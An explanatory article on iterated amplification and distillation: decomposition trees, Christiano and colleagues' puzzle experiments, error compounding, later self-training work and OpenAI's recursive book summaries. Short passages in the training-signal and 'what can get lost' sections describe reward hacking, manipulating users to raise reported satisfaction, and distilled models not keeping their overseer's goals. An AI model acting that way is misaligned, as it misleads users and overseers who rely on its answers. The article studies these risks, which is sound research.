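# Training and distilling models on the outputs of decomposition trees

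## Decomposition trees and why one would train on them

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, splitting some of those again, answering the ones at the bottom, and combining the answers back up to the top. Language models can do all of this work, and a tree of model calls can produce a better answer than one call to the same model, but it usually takes longer and costs more. To avoid this, one can run the tree on many questions, record the outputs, and train a single model on them until it gives similar answers in one call, a step called distillation. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made distillation half of a 2018 proposal called iterated amplification, in which each trained model helps produce the training data for the next.

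### One question as a tree

Suppose a city has two designs for a public transit system and wants to know which is better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, picked this case because it has no good training signal. A model could learn to imitate human verdicts, but those may be far from the best ones. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but then each new data point takes ten years to arrive. So they sketched a tree, which looks roughly like this in abridged form:

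- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of riders does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people will use it, and can it carry them?
    - How fast and how reliable is it?
  - Which costs more?
    - What does construction cost, going by comparable projects?
    - What does maintenance cost over the years?
    - What does it do to the landscape and to life in the city?
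    - How should costs now weigh against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each?

The full sketch has 28 questions, counting the top one, and then trails off in an ellipsis.

Each question in a tree is a node, and a node that isn't split further is a leaf. The overseer, which can be a human, a program or a model, splits questions and combines answers. When separate components write the subquestions and answer them, the first is called the decomposer and the second the solver. A language model program, or pipeline, is a sequence of model calls that a programmer fixes in advance, each with its own prompt. Amplification means letting an overseer answer with the help of several calls to the current model, so that together they do better than a single call.

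Much of the judgment in a decomposition tree goes into combining answers. In an invented example, the leaves return estimates that design A costs 2 billion to build and 60 million a year to run, and that design B costs 1.5 billion to build and 100 million a year to run. To compare them, the node above also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less future costs count. At 3% a year, running costs in perpetuity come to 2 billion for A and 3.3 billion for B, so A is cheaper overall. At 10% they come to 0.6 billion and 1 billion, so B is cheaper. The crossover is at 8%. The construction data can't settle which rate is right. Choosing it is a value judgment, made at one small node near the bottom of the tree.

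The decomposition doesn't have to be good. Christiano and colleagues stress that the subanswers only need to help at all. If a model answers even slightly better with them than without them, that difference can be used for training.

### What the tree costs

A tree with three subquestions per question and four levels below the top has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, so at one call per node it takes 121 calls instead of one. A fifth level would bring the total to 364. If the 40 nodes that have subquestions each need one call to split the question and another to combine the answers, the 121-node tree takes 161 calls.

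Waiting time grows more slowly, because calls on the same level can run in parallel. At three seconds a call, 161 calls in a row take eight minutes. In parallel they take nine rounds (four of splitting, one of answering, four of combining), or 27 seconds. Running calls in parallel does not reduce the number of tokens they read (a token is a word or piece of a word). *Agent Capsules* (2026), a paper on pipelines of several model calls, accounts for each call's input tokens, fixed delay and output tokens, and the input includes shared context that every call reads again in full. If the transit plans run to 50,000 tokens and all 121 calls read them, the tree reads about 6 million tokens. It reads far fewer when the overseer can give each call only the pages it needs.

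Anthropic's research product uses a very shallow tree, in which a lead agent sends subquestions to several subagents and writes up what they return. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. It also reports that the research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, which outsiders can't check. The post warns that the design suits tasks with many independent parts, which most coding tasks lack.

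The price can also be modest. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had a model write code that splits a long input and calls models on the pieces. The 20 questions in their hardest test are about nearly every pair of entries in a long list. One call to GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 at an average of $0.16 a question. With three levels of recursion and a smaller model handling the subcalls, the score was 76.0 at $0.39. The version without subcalls scored 43.9, so more than half of the gain came from the code alone. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, extra depth didn't help on this test, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to syntax errors that spread into the subcalls.

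A small reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), got worse results with the method on the simple task of finding a phrase in a long text. DeepSeek v3.2 took 3.6 seconds per question on its own, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion and 344.5 seconds with two, while accuracy fell from 100% to 85% to 70%. Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so 70% means 14 right answers, but the slowdown is too large to be noise. Trees are worth the extra time on questions too big for one call, but can do harm on smaller ones.

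Training changes this calculation because the tree runs only while the training data is being made. Suppose a developer runs the 161-call tree on 10,000 questions and uses the outputs to train a model that answers in one call. Leaving aside the compute used for training, this takes fewer calls than running the tree on every user question once users have asked slightly more than 10,000 questions.

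Besides speed, another reason to train on decomposition trees is that they may be the only source of a training signal for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. Christiano and Amodei describe such tasks as the method's target in a post for OpenAI.

### Four terms from machine learning

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the usual purpose as moving skills from a large, expensive model to a smaller one with little loss. With a decomposition tree, the teacher is the whole tree, and the student may be the same model that the tree calls at each node.

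In the classical version the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token as well as its choice. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimize at each position as

$$-\sum_{a} q(a)\,\log \pi(a) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi(a)$ the student's. The entropy $H(q)$ depends on the teacher alone, so training can only reduce the last term, the KL divergence. It measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's, and it is zero when the two agree. A tree has no ready-made distribution of this kind for its final answer, which comes out of many separate calls. The simpler course is to train the student on the text of the answer.

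**Supervised learning from demonstrations** uses examples that pair an input with the output a person or a stronger system gave for it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. Distilling from a teacher's text is supervised learning in which the teacher provides the demonstrations.

**Reinforcement learning from a reward** does not need examples of good answers. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can therefore find answers that nobody demonstrated, including ones that score well for bad reasons.

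**Chain of thought** is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, instead of answering directly. It can break a problem into parts much as a tree does, but in one growing text. In the notation of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each step appends the model's next output to the text $x_t$, and the model reads the whole text each time. In a recursive system, each subproblem gets a fresh text, and only its answer returns to the parent. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a hybrid called least-to-most prompting, in which a model first lists subquestions and then solves them in order, with the earlier subanswers in view.

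### Three kinds of training signal

To train on answer pairs, the trainer keeps only the top question and the final answer. The 161 calls in the example above then yield one pair, or 40 if the trainer treats every node with subquestions as a top question, since each of those answers also came from a tree. Christiano and colleagues trained on question-and-answer pairs and described the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training". They used only one level of splitting to produce each target, with the current model answering the subquestions.

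The training example keeps the tree's conclusion, with whatever quality the tree gave it, but not the subquestions, the evidence or the 3% discount rate. Christiano and colleagues count this partly as a benefit, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often less efficient than looking at the whole, and a student with no steps to copy is free to find a shortcut. That shortcut could also be a bad one. If A is the design with more stations in most of the training examples, a student could learn to answer by counting stations.

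*Node pairs* are the recorded input and output of every call, such as a question and its subquestions, or a set of subanswers and the conclusion drawn from them. The example tree yields 161 of these records. They preserve how the question was split up and the answers combined, and they allow process supervision (feedback on each intermediate step), whereas answer pairs allow only outcome supervision (feedback on the final answer). Each record can also be checked separately. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives an example with chains of tasks. Each call solves one task, a program checks the result, and a fresh call takes the remaining tasks. The training set included 2,479 of the 2,809 teacher calls. Of those included, 2,277 had answers that passed the check, and 202 stopped correctly after two failures. A dataset of only correct answers would leave out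 those 202 examples of giving up.

A single record leaves out the rest of the tree, so it can't show whether a correct subanswer was useful to the question above it. The larger drawback is that a student trained on node pairs learns to do the work of one node, so it still needs a tree around it when it runs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 filtered runs of a 480-billion-parameter one, focusing on the top-level job of splitting the input and launching subcalls. The small model's scores in the recursive setup rose by a median of 28.3% over four kinds of task, and it ran more than three times as fast, mostly because it made fewer mistakes. But it still made subcalls. Training on node pairs makes a tree better and cheaper to run, but replacing the tree with a single call takes a further step.

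*Scores and preferences.* The tree can also judge an answer written by another model. If that model recommends design B, the tree's subquestions can check whether the recommendation gets the costs right, overlooks a group of riders, or mentions the risks. The tree combines the results into a score, or compares two recommendations and picks the better one. The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used only supervised learning in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would work this way.

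A score greatly compresses the tree's judgment. It doesn't contain a better answer, and if the trainer keeps only the total, it doesn't show which part of the recommendation was weak. But training on scores doesn't limit the student to answers the tree could have written. The danger, as with other rewards, is that the student learns to raise its score without giving better answers. Christiano and colleagues note that a system trained to maximize the satisfaction users report may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the users. A tree that checks costs, riders and risks separately is presumably harder to fool than a single quick check, but more parts don't always make a better judge. When Anthropic graded its research reports for accuracy, citations, completeness and other qualities, it tried several judges for the separate components and found that a single call with a single prompt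 was more consistent and closer to human judgment.

### What can get lost

Whichever signal the trainer picks, it is an open question whether the fast model is as good as the slow process. Song and Zheng cite work in which students closely imitated a teacher's style of answering but lacked the competence behind it. They also describe scaling studies in which, past a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student of the same size and training budget. This is a concern for trees because a tree is meant to be a much stronger teacher than a single call. Long outputs are also a problem because a student trained only on a teacher's text has never seen the situations that its own mistakes create. Its small errors can compound, and in the worst case their total effect grows with the square of the output's length.

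The other question is whether the fast model keeps the slow process's goals and restraint. The transit tree checks for risks every time because it has a node for that, and it discounts the future at 3% because an overseer chose that rate. A student trained on its answers has neither the node nor the rate, only a tendency to reach similar conclusions. On questions like those in training, a student with different priorities may give the same answers, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that it kept the tree's goals. Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists preserving alignment during distillation as a condition of success, meaning that the trained model goes on serving what the overseer values. A student could meet this condition without matching the tree's scores, and vice versa.

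## The iterated amplification training loop and its first experiments

Distilling a tree once gives, at best, a student that answers as well as the tree. In iterated amplification, the student then answers the tree's subquestions. If it answers them better than the old model did, the tree's answers improve and become the next training targets. Christiano and colleagues built this loop for their 2018 paper and tested it on small algorithmic puzzles, where a program can check every answer.

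### Four processes at once

The loop involves an overseer, H, and a model in training, X. H answers a question by asking X several subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues write the two of them together as $\text{Amplify}^{H}(X)$. X starts with random weights, so at first it's no help at all. Four processes then run in parallel:

1. H answers questions with help from X. A program draws a question $Q$ from a distribution $D$. H poses a subquestion $Q_1$, X returns an answer $A_1$, and H can read it before posing $Q_2$. After a fixed number of subquestions H gives the final answer $A$. The program records the whole exchange.
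2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict H's decisions, i.e. which subquestion H would pose next and what H would conclude.
3. H′ stands in for H. It answers many more questions with help from X, and this time the program keeps only the pairs $(Q, A)$.
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning.

H′ is needed because the method is meant for human overseers, whose time is expensive. H′ should need far less data than X, since it only learns to ask subquestions and combine the answers, while X has to learn the whole task. But H can't provide all the examples at the start, because X returns nonsense early in training, and how H handles nonsense is a poor guide to how H will use good subanswers later. So H keeps supplying new examples and H′ keeps training on them.

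X first learns to copy H's answers to questions simple enough for H to answer alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X learns these too. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) describes a series of systems in which $X_k$ answers the subquestions used to train a stronger $X_{k+1}$. This is a good way to think about the process, but the 2018 implementation trains a single X continuously instead of separate generations, and the targets stay ahead of X as it improves.

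X gets no signal from outside the loop about whether its answers are right. AlphaZero and similar game-playing programs also learn from a slower version of themselves, but the rules of the game determine who won. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the results. This suits questions like the transit comparison, which depend partly on value judgments, but it also means that X inherits H's mistakes. Later experiments explored this problem with deliberately faulty overseers.

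### The 13th power of a permutation

Permutation powering is the easiest of the puzzles to do by hand. A permutation $\sigma$ sends each item in a set to exactly one place, with no two items going to the same place. This one acts on the numbers 1 to 8:

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(x)$ | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The 13th power $\sigma^{13}(x)$ is where $x$ ends up after 13 applications of the rule. To find $\sigma^{13}(1)$, H uses the fact that 13 = 6 + 6 + 1:

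- H asks X for $\sigma^{6}(1)$, and X answers 4.
- H asks X for $\sigma^{6}(4)$, and X answers 7.
- H looks up $\sigma(7)$ in the table, finds 5, and gives 5 as the answer.

This is correct. Starting from 1, the rule goes 4, 7, 5, 3 and back to 1, so 13 steps lead to the same place as 3 steps, which is 5.

The program then trains X to answer 5 when it sees the permutation and the question $\sigma^{13}(1)$, without including the two sixth powers in the training example. H didn't need to see the whole table. It only halved the power, copied X's first answer into the second question, and did one lookup because 13 is odd. H′ has to learn only this short routine. Christiano and colleagues call such a lookup a primitive question, meaning that the correct answer comes straight from the table without involving X.

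X learned sixth powers the same way, from cubes, which came from lookups alone. Once X can compute 13th powers in one call, H can use them to compute the 26th and 27th.

Without X, H would have to split each sixth power into two cubes and each cube into three lookups. The full tree would then take 2 × 2 × 3 + 1 = 13 lookups, the same number as applying the rule 13 times. The decomposition saves no work when run as a recursive program, and Christiano and colleagues say the same is true of their other puzzles. It helps only when a trained X can answer the subquestions directly.

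### One level per target

H never runs the full tree to make a training target. For the 63rd power, the full tree would take 63 lookups and 30 intermediate questions. H instead expands only one level, which takes two calls to X and one lookup. The answer is the same if X is right about the 31st powers.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, regard this as the key property of the method, because the number of calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their example, which they had not implemented, is long multiplication. A model learns single-digit products and how to split larger ones, then trains on its own answers to slightly larger problems, and repeats this as the problems grow. If each round works, the model eventually computes 79,332 × 2,927 in one call, without anyone running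 the full tree for that product.

For this to work, X must have trained on the subquestions. If $D$ contained only powers from 32 to 63, H would ask X for powers from 16 to 31, which X had never trained on, and the targets would be useless. Training would never start, because no question in $D$ would be simple enough for H to answer by lookup alone. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by picking one of five ranges with equal probability (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a power within it. If they had drawn evenly from all 62 powers, squares and cubes would have made up 3% of the questions and the top range 52%.

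With real questions, the designer has to construct $D$. The designer would naturally start with the questions people want answered, but would also have to add the subquestions that H is likely to ask, their subquestions, and so on. The proportions also matter because they determine how much of X's limited capacity goes to each kind of question.

If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an "exponentially large team of copies of H". Evans and colleagues object that this can't work in general, because no model can compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. They add that research on hard problems often settles for an approximation, and that AlphaZero's network plays very strong but imperfect Go.

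Some problems have shortcuts. For example, one can compute the 32nd power of a permutation in five steps by repeatedly squaring the whole permutation. X can learn a shortcut like this because the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training". Christiano and colleagues didn't examine what X had learned to do. But all of their puzzles have known direct solutions, so the experiments can't show what happens when a question has no shortcut.

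### Five puzzles

In each puzzle, X answers questions about a large context, such as a graph. Full-size contexts have 64 elements. The last column of the table shows how many times in total the experimenters consulted H, the "decomposition oracle", during training.

| Puzzle | Question | One level of decomposition | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does $x$ end up after $k$ steps, for $k$ from 2 to 63? | Ask for half the power twice; look up one more step if $k$ is odd | 7,000 |
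| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions like $x := 3$ or $x := f(y, z)$? | Look up the definition, ask for $y$ and $z$, look up $f$ | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing vertex $x$? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ in a directed graph with 128 edges? | Ask for the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
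| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all six-bit inputs matching a pattern like 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

A subquestion can be as large as the original question. To find the first vertex on the path from $x$ to $y$, H asks X the same question, then gets another candidate, which is either a second answer from X or a random neighbor of $x$. H checks that both candidates are neighbors of $x$, asks X for their distances to $y$, and returns the closer one. The full decomposition tree would be infinite, but the method works as a training step because H's answer only has to be a bit better than X's current one, and the random neighbors give X something to start learning from.

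X was a small Transformer that Christiano and colleagues trained from scratch on a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. They started with contexts of size 8 and increased the size each time X could predict at least 85% of its targets, up to 64. X read each context once and then answered a batch of questions about it, including H′'s subquestions, which made training about ten times faster.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the true answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with "at worst a modest slowdown". OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not surpass it. By that standard, the experiment succeeded. Success wasn't obvious beforehand, since X was learning from targets that depended on its own answers and kept changing.

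Amplification would require much less human input than supervised learning. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while supervised learning took tens of millions of labeled examples. X still needed a huge number of question-answer pairs, but H′ and X produced them without further help from H. Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks would need many more calls, because imitating a human's decompositions might itself require a high-quality language model. They still expect learning to decompose to need much less human input than learning the task, since decomposing is strictly easier than solving.

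Producing one training pair takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trains on each pair about ten times before the program discards it. Making a pair therefore takes about as much computation as training on it, which roughly doubles the total computation per question. Christiano and colleagues kept the training time the same by making pairs and training on them in parallel on separate hardware.

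### What the puzzles leave out

The biggest simplification is that H was a hand-written algorithm instead of a human, and it always split the question correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up real tasks that matter, and whether a model could learn the messier ways in which they would do it. OpenAI wrote in its post that using people would have introduced complications and that it planned to do so later.

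The paper lists three more simplifications. A program can compute the answers to the puzzles, which made the experiments easy to evaluate, but the method is meant for tasks without such answers. The question distribution was usable from the start, so it didn't have to be built around H's subquestions. X learned only by imitation, not from a reward.

Evans and colleagues point out another limitation. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of puzzle, and each puzzle breaks into smaller puzzles of the same kind. The transit question, however, breaks into questions about construction prices, rider numbers and interest rates. A single model would have to answer all of them, and H would have to know many ways to split questions.

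The puzzles are also easier than real tasks because their primitive questions, the leaves of the tree, are lookups with guaranteed correct answers. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, a leaf is a question like whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and people get some of those wrong.

### How errors could compound

Suppose X answers questions at some level correctly 99% of the time, and that H needs two subanswers from X to answer a question one level up. If the errors are independent and H can't recover from a wrong subanswer, H's answer is right with probability 0.99² = 98%. If X learns these answers perfectly, H will be right 96% of the time at the next level, and in general

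$$\text{accuracy after } d \text{ levels} = p^{\,2^d}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and perfect distillation, this gives 92% accuracy after three levels, 85% after four and about 72% after five. If X gets a further 1% wrong each time it learns from H's answers, accuracy after five levels is 53%.

Christiano and colleagues looked for this pattern in permutation powering by plotting accuracy separately for each of the five ranges of powers, the deepest being 32 to 63. They found the effect, but it was small. At every depth, X was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because it needs several of X's answers to be right at once.

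The calculation above is probably too pessimistic for these puzzles because it fixes the error rate at 1%, when the rate can keep falling. Squares and cubes need only lookups, so their targets quickly become perfect, and X can train on them until it almost never gets them wrong. The program also keeps replacing old training pairs with new ones, so wrong targets from early in training don't persist. If X's accuracy at the bottom rises from 99% to 99.9%, the same formula gives 97% after five levels instead of 72%.

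H can also catch some of X's mistakes. If X names a first vertex that isn't next to the starting point, H returns a question mark, meaning "unknown", instead of a distance. This does less harm further up the tree than a wrong distance would.

It's less clear that errors on real questions would shrink like this. A model that misjudges construction costs 2% of the time may keep doing so however long it trains, because the questions at the bottom of the tree have no table of correct answers. Small errors would then compound much as in the formula, unless H asks for the same thing in several ways or notices inconsistent answers.

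Instability is a separate risk. X trains on targets made with its own answers, so a bad stretch of training can produce bad targets, which make X worse still. To dampen this, Christiano and colleagues didn't use the latest version of X to answer subquestions. They used a running average of its weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training. In the usual form of this technique, called Polyak averaging, each batch changes the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ by a small step towards the current weights $\theta$:

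$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta.$$

A sudden bad update to X then barely affects the subanswers. In early experiments this seemed to make training more stable without slowing it down much. The runs lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches, so the averaged model was never far behind X.

### Attempts with language models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of the full loop with a language model. In the full loop, an overseer splits questions written in ordinary language, a model trains to answer those questions directly, and the improved model goes back into the tree, over several rounds. In 2019 Evans and colleagues counted one implementation of any kind, the 2018 paper, and no published research on tasks in natural language. They proposed three projects to change this, including one on high-school mathematics, but weren't working on them.

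Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) cites work in which people assisted by an unreliable language model answered questions better than either did alone, which is amplification without distillation. OpenAI's later project on summarizing books trained a model on the pieces of a tree, but still used the tree to produce the final summaries. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the proposed ways of supervising models on tasks that are hard to judge, but the earlier experiments it cites are all on debate, where models argue for competing answers in front of a judge.

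The experiment closest to the full loop is on addition. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, started with ByT5, a pretrained language model with 582 million parameters. They first trained it on examples generated by a script to add numbers of up to six digits in two ways. The fast way was to write the answer directly, and the slow way was to do one step of school arithmetic, adding the last digits and leaving a problem one digit shorter. For 141 + 123, the slow step gives a final digit of 4 and leaves 14 + 12.

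After training on six digits, the model could do the slow step on seven-digit numbers almost perfectly, but its fast answers to them were poor. It could therefore produce its own training targets by shortening a seven-digit problem to six digits, where its fast answers were good. It then trained on these targets to answer seven-digit problems directly. Repeating this one digit at a time, the model reached 29 digits at over 98% accuracy, after 22 rounds in which it received no correct answers from outside.

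This has the main parts of iterated amplification: a decomposition, subanswers from the current model, distillation into a direct answer, and repetition. But each problem has only one subproblem, so the tree is a chain, and errors grow much more slowly than in a branching tree. At 99% accuracy per round, a chain would still be 80% accurate after 22 rounds, whereas a tree with two subproblems per level would fall below 80% after five.

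Even so, Zhang and Parkes found that errors were the main obstacle. They call the problem "error avalanching" and blame it for the failure of earlier self-training attempts after a few rounds. To reduce errors, they had the model repeatedly shorten the problem and make a fast guess at every length, then used the majority answer. The model also had to solve many equivalent versions of a question, and the program discarded answers that disagreed. Accumulated errors still ended the training eventually. A smaller version with 300 million parameters needed correct examples of up to eight digits and reached 24 digits.

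*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports the same difficulty, also in arithmetic, with models that train on their own answers to gradually harder problems. When single models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit number, only 31% of their answers were right on average. Keeping only answers on which at least four of five separately trained models agreed raised this to 93.3%. This filter removes errors only if the models make different mistakes, and a bad decomposition would probably cause them all to make the same one.

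Some newer methods use decomposition to make practice problems, without combining the subanswers. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes easier variants of a problem it can't solve, then easier variants of those, until it reaches ones it can solve. It then trains on the variants from easiest to hardest. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on undergraduate integration problems from about 1% to 82%. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher splits a hard problem into two or three easier ones that teach the skills needed to solve it. The teacher already has a verified solution and the correct answer, whereas iterated amplification is meant to work on problems where nobody has either.

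It is also unclear whether such loops produce anything new. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that trained on programs it had generated itself, using an exact checker and no stronger model. It improved each round, but the original model overtook it when both could make enough attempts at each problem. The training had mostly made rare successes more common. The experiment didn't use decomposition, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the same test would be worth running on a model trained with trees. If the untrained model could find the tree's answers with enough attempts, the tree would only be saving time.

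Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, says that it trains its language models with iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes amplification as spending more computation, with techniques like chain of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses, and doesn't mention splitting questions into subquestions. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the company says that they beat the best open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks. It calls the method an alignment strategy, but the results it published with the models all measure capability.

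Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends this to a model with 671 billion parameters. According to the company, the model matched a version of DeepSeek's R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time, with 60% shorter chains of reasoning. Deep Cogito presents this as evidence that the model had absorbed part of its own reasoning. It also says that distilling answers without the chains of thought "is not useful", and that it had to use a different approach. This counts against the 2018 recipe, which trains on answers alone, but Deep Cogito gives no data to support it.

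Chain of thought may be the main reason no one has tried the full loop. It gives a model a slower but better version of itself to learn from, without an overseer, a decomposer or a carefully built question distribution, so most developers who want a stronger teacher have little reason to build a decomposition tree.

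## Summarizing whole books with human feedback on each part

In OpenAI's book project, people took the role that a hand-written algorithm had in the 2018 puzzles. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the people who gave it feedback hadn't read the books. The team, which included Christiano, describes the method as iterated amplification with two changes: a fixed program splits the task, and training starts at the leaves instead of using the entire tree. The model therefore learns only to summarize the text it receives, not to decompose the task.

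### From chunks to one summary

The program cuts a book into chunks of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. The model summarizes each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes. Above that level, the program joins up to eight summaries at a time for the model to summarize, until only one is left.

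An average book has about 200 chunks and 20 summaries on the next level. The model summarizes those 20 in about three groups, and a last call combines the three results. That comes to roughly 224 calls, nine in ten of which take the book's own text as input.

A chunk from the middle of a novel makes little sense by itself, so the program also gives the model as many summaries of earlier parts from the same depth of the tree as fit in the window. Every task in the tree then has the same form, some earlier summaries followed by a text to summarize. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for the leaves and the level above, but a single model for all levels worked better.

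### Feedback at one node

To get feedback on a node above the leaves, the team first had its best model summarize everything below that node. A labeler then read those summaries and either wrote a summary of them (a demonstration) or chose the better of two written by the model (a comparison). The criteria were coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, a summary was also expected to describe larger developments instead of listing events.

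This is amplification with a human overseer. A labeler can use a dozen model-written summaries to judge a summary of about 7,000 tokens of text without reading the text itself. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a task at one node. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time labelers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

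The model first learned from the demonstrations by supervised learning. The comparisons then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict labelers' choices. It gives a summary $y$ of a text $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers the first summary:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

A lead of one point means that the labeler should pick that summary 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarizer $\pi$ to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model $\pi_0$ that it started from:

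$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in most runs, a summary that training has made 22,000 times more probable loses only 0.2 points. Despite this penalty, the model developed some odd habits, and at one stage it strongly favored summaries that opened with "[X] reflects". Partly for this reason, the team began each round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model instead of the best model trained with reinforcement learning.

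Comparisons, in which labelers choose between the model's attempts, were a good use of labelers' time. On the opening chunks of books, a labeler needed 6.5 minutes to read a chunk and write a demonstration, but only 1.8 minutes per comparison when making three at a time. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of data on a model with 6 billion parameters. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations, while training on 10,000 of each clearly beat training on 20,000 demonstrations. Once the model reached a certain quality, then, comparisons improved it more than further demonstrations did.

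One drawback of this saving is that labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the leaves meant other summaries. If a leaf summary names the wrong murderer, a summary one level up that repeats the mistake still counts as accurate. Rewards also weren't passed between nodes, so a leaf summary earned nothing extra for a detail that proved important at the top. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers and the model go back to the book when the summaries were confusing, but GPT-3's context window was too short, and doing so would have complicated the labelers' work and the software.

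### Inputs that change during training

The inputs to the upper nodes of the tree are written by a model, so they change as the model is trained, even though the book's text does not. A summarizer might learn to combine summaries written by an earlier model. Training also changes the summaries it writes, so when it runs the whole tree, it has to combine summaries it never saw in training. The mismatch grows higher up the tree and later in the book, where the model wrote more of the input. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift.

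The team dealt with this shift by training in stages. They first used only the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 chunks that open a book. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the node that combines them, which completes the "first subtree". Only then did they train on nodes from the whole tree. This order also kept labelers from wasting time on upper nodes whose inputs were still gibberish. The team had no fixed rule for when to start the next stage and moved on when the model seemed good enough. They didn't measure how much damage the shift did, but they noticed that more training on the leaves usually led to better-rated summaries one level up.

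### How good the summaries were

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book review site Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 could have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. The average human-written summary got about a 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single task in the tree, because errors from every level accumulate in the final summary.

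Reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised learning on demonstrations alone at 175 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6 billion. The models trained with reinforcement learning had seen far more data, which may explain part of the gap.

Surprisingly, training on the upper levels of the tree mattered little. A model trained only on the first subtree, with no practice on later chapters or on nodes above the first combining step, summarized whole books about as well as a model trained on the full tree. This can make training less expensive, and it makes sense when every node requires the same kind of work. But it leaves little evidence that human feedback on the highest nodes, where people most need help from a model, improved anything.

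The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues never found out why. They hadn't tuned the settings of their largest models much, because of the cost. Labelers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent, so feedback from upper nodes was noisier. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, although leaves make up most of the tree when the model summarizes a book. None of these possible causes explains well why more data made the model worse at every level, and the team couldn't rule out a bug or chance.

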